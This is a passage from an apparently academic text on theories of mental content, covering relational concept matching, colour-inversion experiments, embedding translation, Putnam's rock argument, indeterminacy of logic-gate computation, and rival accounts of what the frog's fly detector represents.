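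In these experiments, one web is a copy of the other with very small changes. The results therefore show that relations can be enough to match concepts when people's webs are very similar, but not that people's webs are that similar. The program also handled some larger differences. It found a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven, and in an example with four concepts in each system, it matched three pairs and left the fourth unmatched. Later versions handled richer information. *ABSURDIST II* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2004) allowed for several types of relation, including ones with a direction, and *Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) applied the program to translating dictionaries and recognising objects.

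ABSURDIST gives a partial answer to Fodor. It avoids the circularity he objects to because it measures how alike two roles are without assuming that the two people share any belief or concept. But it does assume that a distance of 7 means the same for both people. If John's numbers were all twice as large as Joan's, the program could fail to match their concepts even though the relative distances were the same. A theorist could correct for that by rescaling, but would still have to explain why the relation measured in John is similarity, as it is in Joan.

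Goldstone and Rogosky claim only that matched concepts correspond, not that they have identical content. Correspondence is stronger than similarity. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile but does not correspond to it, because John has another concept that fits hers better. Correspondence therefore depends on the other concepts in the two webs. If John had no concept of a crocodile and Joan had none of an alligator, the program might well match the two that remained. That match would be reasonable for a translator with no better option, but it would be odd to say that John's concept of an alligator changed its content when he learned about crocodiles.

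### Symmetrical webs and the world outside them

Relations can distinguish two concepts even when both have the same list of distances to the other concepts. In one test with five concepts, two had the distances 187, 278, 333 and 400, and ABSURDIST matched both correctly every time. The two concepts had different neighbours at those distances, and the program could distinguish the neighbours.

An automorphism removes that kind of clue. If we change the distance between "cat" and "lion" from 3 to 5 in both English and German, "lion" is 5 away from both of the other words. Swapping "cat" and "shark" now leaves every distance unchanged. "Lion" still has a unique match, but "cat" fits "Hai" as well as it fits "Katze", and a program can choose between them only by chance. Privileging some inferences doesn't solve this problem. One of Sellars's standard examples of an inference that helps to determine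 content goes from the claim that one place lies east of another to the conclusion that the second lies west of the first. Like the beliefs about left and right, this inference survives a swap of the two words. If Joan and John had only inferences like this one, nothing in their webs could show that her "east" matches his "east" rather than his "west".

Exact symmetries are probably rare in a large web, but near symmetries can cause the same problem because two people's webs differ. If swapping two of Joan's concepts would change the distances between her concepts by less than they already differ from John's, the wrong match might fit better than the right one.

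Even a perfect match does not determine what either person's concepts are about. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that their program can match a concept of Joan's to one of John's but cannot establish that both are concepts of mushrooms. A person on Earth and their duplicate on Twin Earth have webs that match completely, although they use "water" for different liquids. If we permuted the referents of everyone's words in the same way, all the matches between people would remain.

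The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum seemed to claim more in 1991. They wrote that we could rename everything in an enormous database of facts "G001", "G002" and so on, and still work out what each name must be, "using our knowledge of the world". They may be right, but a reader who used that knowledge would be matching the database to a web of concepts that are already about things.

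### Inverted colours

Philosophers have asked whether one person's experience of red might be like another person's experience of green, a possibility usually traced to John Locke. Asking the two to name colours would not reveal this, because both learned the word "red" from things like ripe tomatoes. But they might still differ in which colours they find similar.

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected online similarity judgments for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which include each colour paired with itself. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and estimated the distances between colours for each group. They compared pairs of groups with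 no members in common and repeated each kind of comparison with 20 random samples.

To match the colours, the researchers used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. This method searches for a table T in which the entry T(i, k) gives how strongly colour *i* for one group corresponds to colour *k* for the other. A good table pairs colours so that distances in one group are close to the corresponding distances in the other. The method therefore tries to minimise the sum of (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² × T(i, k) × T(j, l), where D and D′ are the distances in the two groups. It can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the table with the best fit. They used the colour names only afterwards, to check the result.

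| Groups compared | Correct colour came first | Correct colour in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The failure in the third row is easy to miss with ordinary statistics. In one such comparison, the correlation between the two groups' distances was 0.66, high enough to suggest substantial agreement, even though the match failed. To calculate a correlation, we have to assume that red for one group corresponds to red for the other. Reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, and this local difference probably spoiled the match. An earlier study by the same team, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), had a similar result, with a correlation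 of 0.57 but only 7.53% of colours matched.

These results have different implications for different kinds of colour inversion. Suppose red and green things swapped appearances for one person, and all other colours stayed the same. Red and orange things would look very different to this person, so the method should match their red with other people's green. If everyone in one group were like this, the researchers would have seen the swap.

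Another kind of inversion would rearrange all the colours at once while preserving every similarity between them. Such a rearrangement is called an automorphism. If the colours had an exact one, the method could not distinguish the correct match from the inverted one, and we would expect about half of the comparisons between typical groups to come out inverted. But all 20 comparisons were well above chance, which is good evidence that people's colour similarities are too asymmetric for a perfect inversion, at least for these 93 colours.

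However, the experiment can't show whether any particular person has inverted colours. A few such people in each group of 128 wouldn't show up in the group's average. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that testing one person would take more than 4,000 judgments. They also say that matching structures are necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient. Someone's experiences might stand in the same relations as other people's and still have qualities that nobody else's have. The researchers mention that large language models produce colour similarities that match those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models experience colours.

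### Translating between embedding models

A text-embedding model is a neural network that turns text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models trained separately usually give the same text completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between two models' embeddings without training on any text embedded by both.

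They gave it a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other. It learned to convert both kinds of embedding into a common form and back out again. Training rewarded it mainly for meeting three requirements:

- The translations look like genuine embeddings from the target model. Other networks, trained to spot fakes, judge this.
- An embedding translated into the other model's form and back again returns to roughly where it started.
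- Embeddings that were similar to each other before translation are still similar afterwards, and by the same amount.

The third requirement is close to the criterion ABSURDIST uses, but it was not enough alone. For one pair of models, 91% of translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any of the 8,191 others in the test. That share fell to about 0% when the researchers removed any one of several components, including the round trip and the preservation of similarities.

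For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, the figure ranged from 82% to 100%. Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov–Wasserstein transport, the method that worked for colours. They made the task easier by using embeddings of the same texts from both models, but the method paired almost none of them correctly. So even when relations are enough in principle to determine a match, it may still be very hard to find.

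The results were much worse with medical records, which are unlike the passages used in training, and with CLIP, a model trained partly on images. On medical records, the figure for models built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unreliable. In a test with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues plausibly blame the instability of the training method, but runs could also fail because some wrong translations satisfy the requirements nearly as well as the right one. A person with no paired texts would have to find a good run without being able to measure its accuracy.

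A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which can rotate or stretch a space but cannot bend it. If a linear transformation is enough to translate between two models, their embeddings must already have very similar shapes. This might be because there is one best way to represent meanings, or just because the models learned from similar collections of human writing.

Jha and colleagues also used vec2vec to recover information about texts they had not seen. They translated one model's embeddings of 50 company emails into the form used by a second model, which they had access to, and roughly reconstructed the emails from the translations. For some pairs of models, a language model acting as judge found that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, such as a person's name or a lunch order. They could give the second model any text and see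 which embedding it produced, so they already knew how its embeddings were linked to texts. Because the match extended those links to the first model's embeddings, they did not get the content from relations alone.

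## Physical systems that fit more than one computation

To compare two people's webs of concepts, we have to know which web each person has. If a concept's role is causal, physical facts should settle this, because they determine which inner states cause which others. But in *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that physical facts settle very little. He offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs.

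A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. A simple traffic light, for example, goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A physical system implements an automaton if its physical states correspond to the automaton's states and cause one another in the corresponding order. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. The tendencies that Block used to explain the meaning of an arrow in an inner code are also transitions between states. If such transitions are as easy to find as Putnam's proof suggests, a rock has those tendencies too.

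### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The construction starts with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals, and collect all the total states that the rock passes through in each.
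3. Let *a* be the condition of being in any state from the first, third, fifth or seventh minute. Let *b* be the condition of being in any state from the second, fourth or sixth.
4. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, so it runs the automaton.

The rock also implements the traffic light in the same seven minutes if we count its states in the first, fourth and seventh minutes as green, in the second and fifth as amber, and in the third and sixth as red. The method works for any automaton without inputs. The philosopher John Searle similarly thought that his wall would count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

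### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. A system implements an automaton only if being in a state corresponding to A would always lead it to a state corresponding to B. One could also object that *a* is an arbitrary collection of states with nothing in common, much as Lewis objected to unnatural referents. Chalmers doesn't, because he doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support this objection.

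The rock fails this test in two ways, because Putnam's construction reproduces only one run of the automaton. First, the rock's transitions aren't reliable. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is on neither list. Second, the automaton might also have states C and D, with a rule that D follows C, but never enter them when it starts from A. If so, no state of the rock corresponds to C, and nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone from C to D.

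But these two requirements are easy to meet. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a long series of different states, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position it is put in. With the dial at 1, we let the clock's successive states stand for the automaton's states A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they stand for C, D and whatever follows. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never occur. Most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial in this sense, so Putnam's conclusion is nearly right about automata of this kind. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop.

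An automaton with inputs can move to different states depending on the input, so a clock with a dial, which does the same thing whatever the input, cannot implement it. A system that records all its inputs often can, if we label each possible record with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that answers 0 to every number, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it implements the second. He finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata whose states have no internal parts.

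### Parts that vary separately

He solves this by using automata whose states have parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, one for each component, and the rule gives every component's next value. A system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and every combination of values leads to the right next combination. With ten components that each have two possible values, the regions must behave correctly in all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

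A record of inputs no longer helps, because a record kept in one region would not reflect the values of the others, and mixing records from different histories would give wrong results. A false implementation could avoid this by having every region copy the contents of all the regions at every step. With three regions, each would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, which is impossible for any realistic system. Chalmers still thinks that a correct definition should exclude such a system, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move the same item of data around in memory.

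In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop replies to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. This weaker claim may be enough for someone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens in a brain. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989, about whether a system's experience would change if we blocked a connection in a part that was doing nothing at the time.

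The puzzle is less troubling for a theory of content. Block's arrow means "if … then" partly because of what the system would write down in situations that may never arise. So an inferentialist already has a reason to count unrealised transitions, apart from any wish to keep rocks from counting as computers. According to *Computation in Context* (2024), few philosophers now accept that descriptions of physical systems as computers are trivial, and most block Putnam's argument by adding a condition on implementation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops a causal condition with neural networks in mind, where researchers can test how an algorithm maps onto the network.

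### One gate with two truth tables

Chalmers accepts that a system can implement more than one automaton. For example, a computer can run two programs at once, and he would expect two minds if each program were sufficient for one. Two programs usually involve different physical events, but sometimes exactly the same events fit two different computations.

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes one that responds to two voltage ranges, low (0.2–0.7 volts) and high (1.0–1.5 volts). The last two columns of the table give the truth values of the two inputs, then that of the output.

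| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high means true and low means false, the gate computes AND. If high means false and low means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. Both readings meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation, since the gate would respond correctly to every combination of inputs. Unlike Carnap's deviant valuations, both also give the gate an ordinary truth table.

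Two functions related in this way are duals. A few functions are their own duals, meaning that exchanging true and false leaves them unchanged. Examples are NOT and the function that gives the majority value of three inputs. Of the 16 functions of two inputs, only four are their own duals, and each ignores one input. With three inputs the share is 16 out of 256, and with five it is 1 in 65,536. Functions with more inputs are therefore less likely to avoid the problem.

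Connecting the gate to other gates doesn't necessarily help either. If we swap true and false throughout a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, the AND gates become OR gates, the OR gates become AND gates, and the NOT gates stay the same. The new description is as consistent as the old one. This permutes truth values instead of objects, but as in Putnam's example of the cats and cherries, reinterpreting everything together preserves the fit.

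A slide rule physically adds two lengths, but people use it to multiply because its scales are marked so that lengths correspond to logarithms. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2021) makes the same point about a device that adds. The device takes 1 and 2 and gives 3. If we let each number *x* stand for 2ˣ instead, it takes 2 and 4 and gives 8, which is their product.

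### A gate with three levels

In the two-level gate, the physical states are already sorted into high and low, and only the labels are in question. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), the philosopher Oron Shagrir shows that the sorting can also be indeterminate. He describes a gate that responds to low (0–2.5 volts), middle (2.5–5 volts) and high (5–10 volts) inputs. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise in the middle. Even if we fix high as true and low as false, we can group the middle range with either.

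| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low, low | low | F, F → F | F, F → F |
| low, middle | middle | F, F → F | F, T → T |
| low, high | middle | F, T → F | F, T → T |
| middle, middle | middle | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| middle, high | middle | F, T → F | T, T → T |
| high, high | high | T, T → T | T, T → T |

Grouping the middle range with the low range gives AND, and grouping it with the high range gives OR. If we instead grouped high with low and kept the middle separate, two inputs from the combined group would sometimes give an output in that group and sometimes one in the middle, so the inputs' groups would not determine the output's group. Chalmers's conditions exclude this grouping but allow the other two.

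The regrouping does more than swap the labels "true" and "false", although that swap would also turn AND into OR, since they are duals. Shagrir's full example shows this with a second gate that receives the same inputs. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and otherwise in the middle. If we group the middle with the low range, the second gate computes "exactly one is true", and the two gates together add two one-digit binary numbers. The first gate gives the digit to carry, and the second gives the last digit of the sum. If we group the middle with the high range, both gates compute OR and the pair doesn't add. Swapping labels can't account for the change in the second gate, because exchanging true and false doesn't turn "exactly one is true" into OR.

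Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore distinguish indeterminacy in labels from indeterminacy in grouping. To settle the labels, we would need a reason to count one kind of state as true, and to settle the grouping, we would need a reason to ignore some physical differences and not others. The rock argument is an extreme case of grouping without constraints. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation also allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing such an automaton is enough for a mind, the system might have several minds.

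### Whether content decides

Shagrir and Mark Sprevak think that what a system's states represent determines which computation it performs. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir gives the example of a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right sides of its grasping surface. The sensors feed a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high. In one arrangement, high voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. The gate is the same in both, but he thinks we should explain the arm's movements by OR in the first arrangement and by AND in the second.

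Frances Egan, whose book Shagrir was discussing, answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts explain the difference. Pressure produces different voltages in the two arrangements, and the gate responds to those voltages as it always does. We can describe the voltages as representing pressure, but she thinks this doesn't help explain how the arm moves.

Egan seems right that wiring explains why the two arms behave differently, but it doesn't follow that wiring determines whether a gate computes AND or OR. The first arm stays still exactly when there is no pressure on the left and none on the right, so if we count the absence of pressure as true, its gate computes AND. The same redescription is a problem for Shagrir. If the high output represents pressure on at least one side, the low output represents no pressure on either, and knowing what each voltage represents doesn't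 tell us which of the two to count as true.

A neuron in locusts shows how far the surrounding causes can help to identify a computation. The neuron responds to objects on a collision course and helps to trigger escape. Fresco and colleagues discuss work by Fabrizio Gabbiani's team, which found that the neuron combines a signal for the speed of the object's image with one for the image's size. The neuron's branches compress the speed signal logarithmically, and the neuron adds the two signals where they meet. The place where it generates its output then roughly reverses the compression. Adding logarithms and then reversing the compression amounts to multiplying, so the team concluded that the neuron as a whole multiplies.

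This is good evidence that multiplication explains the locust's escape. Fresco and colleagues point out that the meeting point could still serve as an adder for some other part of the brain. They also acknowledge that if what the neighbouring parts compute is indeterminate, the same argument can apply to the larger system.

Inferentialists have a particular reason to resist Shagrir's view. They hoped to explain content by the pattern of inferences or computations a system carries out, but this explanation is circular if we need to know the content before we can identify the computation. Dewhurst (2016) raises this objection in *Individuation Without Representation* and takes it from Gualtiero Piccinini. Shagrir can avoid the circle if content comes from somewhere else, such as causal relations with the environment, but then computation is not the source of that content.

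Content might affect what a system does even if it doesn't decide which computation the system performs. A familiar objection is that computations respond to a state's physical form and not to its meaning, so meaning has no effect. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that content can be causally relevant even though computation is insensitive to it, because one physical state can realise several formal structures. They don't take a position on exactly how these higher-level causes relate to physical causes. Earlier, Michael Rescorla's *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012) defended the relevance of content by denying that digital computation is purely a matter of manipulating forms.

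Harbecke and Shagrir's argument would remove one reason for thinking that what people believe has no influence on what they do. But Egan's question remains, because a change in what the robot arm's voltages represent seems to affect the arm's movement only if the wiring changes too. Showing that content has effects also doesn't explain how a state came to have one content instead of another.

### Whether biological function decides

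Other philosophers appeal to function rather than content, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Piccinini looks at how a computing part interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as sense receptors and muscles. But Shagrir notes that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system, so Nir Fresco and others look at what the system does for the organism in its wider environment.

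A hypothetical plankton has two light receptors whose responses match the three-level gate. It drifts when both receptors are dark, swims upwards when both receive bright light, and otherwise swims sideways. Swimming upwards brings it to food near the surface. Only bright light at both receptors produces this movement, so to explain feeding we group dim light with darkness and get AND. Swimming in either direction also takes the plankton away from competitors. Any light at either receptor makes it swim, so to explain how it avoids competitors we group dim light with bright light and get OR. If natural selection preserved the mechanism because it helped plankton to feed, its function is to compute AND. If selection preserved it for both reasons, it computes both functions, each in its own context.

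This account gives a reason for choosing a grouping without mentioning what the states represent. It gives less reason for choosing the labels, because "swims upwards only if both receptors are bright" is equivalent to "does not swim upwards if either receptor is not bright", and the second description uses OR. The account also makes computation depend on history. Its defenders accept that two physically identical plankton could compute different functions because avoiding competitors had helped the ancestors of only one of them.

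Philosophers also disagree about how to explain mistakes in computation. A function provides a standard that a system can fail to meet, so plankton that swim upwards in the dark have miscomputed. But *Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that miscomputation is easy to explain if a system's physical structure determines what it computes, and hard to explain if the environment helps to determine it. Theories that use biological function to explain content have similar strengths and problems, as the case of the frog's eye shows.

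### Whether computation comes before logic

Dewhurst accepts that nothing inside a gate makes it an AND gate or an OR gate, but he denies that this leaves its computation indeterminate. On his view, a computation is a systematic transformation of physical states, and the table of voltages describes it completely. Suppose one gate outputs 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts, and another outputs 5 volts if at least one input is. Either could serve as an AND gate in some circuit. But if we send 0 volts and 5 volts to both, the first outputs 0 volts and the second outputs 5, so we can tell them apart without calling either voltage "true" or "false". For the three-level gate, the computation is the full table with three ranges, and we add the groupings when we use the gate for logic.

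A serious problem with this view is that it makes voltages part of what a gate computes. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one, which runs on water pressure, would then compute different things, as would two electrical gates that used different voltage ranges. Dewhurst concedes that on a strict reading, perhaps no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter, but that brings back the question of how to group the states.

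Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes solving this by ignoring the particular voltages and keeping only the pattern of differences a gate responds to. The electrical and hydraulic gates then compute the same thing. Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, argues that this proposal leads to an absurdity, as does any view on which structure alone identifies the digits 0 and 1. Swapping the digits turns AND into OR and OR into AND, and leaves NOT unchanged. Doherty treats this swap as an automorphism and concludes that the digits have the same structural profile. Anyone who distinguishes them only by structure would therefore have to say there is only one digit.

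The argument applies to Dewhurst's pair of gates but not to a single gate. Exchanging high and low in a single gate's table gives a different table, whereas exchanging high and low in the pair, and also exchanging the two gates, leaves the whole pattern unchanged. Even so, the pair's structure shows that there are two digits, because the gates agree when their inputs are the same and disagree when their inputs are different, which would be impossible with only one digit. As with "left" and "right" in the example of the person with only a few beliefs, the relations establish that the digits are different but not which is which.

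Andre Curtis-Trudel accepts that a system can perform several computations, but holds that it performs only one relative to a given scheme for labelling its states. This resembles Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius, which works well for dual gates because we can convert either description of a circuit into the other, without losing anything, by exchanging true and false, and AND and OR. The comparison works less well when the schemes group voltages differently. Shagrir's pair of gates adds under one grouping and computes OR twice under the other. We can't convert one description into the other because each leaves out a difference between voltages that the other keeps. We can recover both from the full table of three voltage ranges, but that table doesn't show which voltages mean true.

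## The frog's fly detector and the attempt to anchor concepts in the world

A complete table of a logic gate's voltages describes only the gate, so it doesn't show what the voltages stand for. The same problem arises for people, because we can assign different referents to all of a person's words without changing any relation among their inner states. The obvious remedy is to let causal links between those states and the world help determine what the states mean. Putnam persuaded many philosophers with his Twin Earth thought experiment that a theory of content needs such links.

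Oscar lives on Earth, and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. They make the same inferences with "water", but most philosophers judge that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. Putnam set the story in 1750, when no chemist knew what water was made of. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth and called a lake "water", he would be mistaken and unable to find out.

The swapping argument compares two interpretations of one thinker, so an inferentialist can hope to find something else inside the thinker that favours one interpretation. In Twin Earth, two thinkers are internally identical, but the correct interpretations of them differ. If that judgment is right, no short-armed role, however detailed, could determine what "water" refers to.

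Harman's long-armed role for "water" includes drinking and washing in H₂O, which is enough to distinguish Oscar from his twin. But Oscar's thoughts about water have many other causes, such as taps, light reflected from puddles, other people's remarks and sometimes a glass of gin. If all of these belong to the role, we still need a reason to say that "water" refers to water rather than to water or gin. Tracking theories try to supply one by holding that a state represents what it detects, carries information about, or has the function of detecting. Philosophers have used the frog's eye as a test case for these theories for decades.

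### What the frog's cells respond to

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded signals from single fibres of the nerve that runs from a frog's eye to its brain. They placed the frog in front of a grey metal hemisphere and moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet on the outside. Most fibres belonged to one of four groups. Three of the groups responded to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming. The fourth, which they called convexity detectors, had more complicated habits:

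- A small dark object moving through the part of the scene that the fibre covered produced a response, and a jerky movement produced a larger one. If the object stopped there, the response continued for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended it.
- A straight dark edge produced no response. A dark square slightly wider than the fibre's field produced one if it entered corner first, but not if it entered edge first.
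- An object lighter than its background produced almost no response unless it cast a shadow.
- A colour photograph of flowers and grass, waved in front of the eye, produced no response. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph produced a strong one, but if the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it, there was none.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. But their stated rule was that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most, and a magnet with a black disk on it has that quality too. They also reported that a frog will leap at any moving object the size of an insect, and will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

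Philosophers usually simplify the case to a single signal that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The signal might mean that a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing is present. In a pond, these nearly always occur together. In the laboratory, a black disk also causes the signal, which is then incorrect on the first two interpretations and correct on the third. "Small, dark, moving thing" is itself a rough description, since the fibres don't respond to such a thing when its background moves with it, and they keep responding after it has stopped.

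### Which causes count

If a state represented everything that caused it, the frog's signal would mean "fly or disk" and could never be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem. The entry's example is an inner symbol that should mean "dog" even though blows to the head also cause it.

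Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another if, under suitable background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. An indication can't be false, but things sometimes fail to perform their functions, so the account allows for misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the example that led Dretske to doubt that this account was enough. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. In that case, the inner magnets misrepresent the surroundings if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske found nothing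 to decide between the two descriptions.

In 1986 Dretske therefore required that, for its state to have determinate content, a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. An animal that could learn to find flies by cues such as their buzz or smell would have no fixed list of cues that its state might represent instead of flies. If the frog can detect flies in only one built-in way, its signal fails this requirement and has no determinate content. Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement later, which brings back the difficulty about the bacteria.

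Fodor tried to explain, without appealing to functions, how a symbol can mean "cow" even though things other than cows sometimes cause it. Lancaster University's *Fodor* calls this robustness. Suppose a horse on a dark night makes someone think "cow". If cows stopped causing this thought, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it if horses stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and held that a symbol means the cause on which its other causes depend.

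Applied to the frog, Fodor's rule favours "dark speck" over "fly" as the meaning of the signal. Flies set off the signal because they are small, dark and moving. If such things no longer set it off, flies wouldn't either, but if all flies turned pale, other dark specks would still work. However, specks set off the signal by casting a small moving shadow on the retina, and they would stop doing so if such shadows had no effect. The same reasoning therefore seems to favour the shadow over the speck, which Fodor would not want. The problem is less serious for cows, because people can recognise a cow in many ways that don't all depend on a single pattern of light, whereas the simplified frog has only one way to detect a speck.

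### Food for the tongue or a speck for the eye

Fodor argued that natural selection does not settle whether the frog's detector means "fly" or "speck". Frogs that missed flies went hungry, which might seem to favour "fly". But if all the flies in a pond are specks and all the specks are flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at specks are equally good for the frog, so we can describe the detector's function either way. Putnam similarly thought that evolution could not settle which of two interpretations was right if both made the same beliefs true.

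The two best-known theories based on selection answer Fodor by looking at how the signal helped frogs. Frogs' eyes responded to specks, which let the frogs catch them, and what they caught fed them. Each step helped the mechanism survive. Ruth Millikan holds that the signal represents food, which comes at the end of this chain, while Karen Neander holds that it represents the speck that starts it.

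Millikan treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, other beavers dive. The slap represents danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it has done so only when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means that food is present.

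One objection is that this content should be far more specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy one with a crow standing next to it, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the eye received information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. Her reply is reasonable, but it makes the signal's meaning depend partly on what information the eye receives. Neander can then ask why the signal means "food", when the eye cannot detect nutrients.

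On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things, and that is what its signal means. The signal can't mean nutritional value, because the eye doesn't respond to it and so can't have been selected for doing so. Neander adds a clause to exclude the light on the retina as the signal's meaning: the eye responds to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. A frog that snaps at a black disk has therefore made no perceptual mistake. But a frog with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, and this is an error.

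Paul Pietroski invented a case that divides the two theories more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, it means red. Millikan accepts this consequence of her own theory, and points out that an animal could never represent food as nourishing if it could represent only the properties that cause its sensory states.

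Neander's result also depends on her use of causation. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* notes that her theory assigns different contents from one on which a state represents what it has the function of varying with. In a normal pond, food varies with the frog's signal even though nourishment doesn't cause the signal, so the second theory would remove the reason for excluding food.

Nicholas Shea requires more of an animal before its states count as representing anything. The animal must produce some result in response to several kinds of input, and selection, learning or the result's contribution to survival must have kept the behaviour going. The content of an inner state is, roughly, the condition that most directly explains how behaviour based on the state succeeds. In his replies to reviewers, Shea says an early visual signal usually has several uses, which would favour "little black thing"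 over "fly". But in the frog as philosophers describe it, the signal has only one use, and the presence of food seems to explain most directly why snapping succeeds. He also thinks intuitions about such cases are almost worthless as evidence.

| Theory | What a state represents | What the frog's signal means | Is a signal caused by a black disk mistaken? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dretske (1986) | What it has the function of indicating, if the animal can learn new ways to detect it | Nothing determinate | No answer |
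| Fodor | The cause on which its other causes depend | Small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Millikan | The condition that let its consumer do its job in the past | Food | Yes |
| Neander | What the sensory system was selected for responding to | Small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Shea | The condition that most directly explains successful behaviour | A speck if the signal has several uses, probably food if it has one | Depends on the uses |

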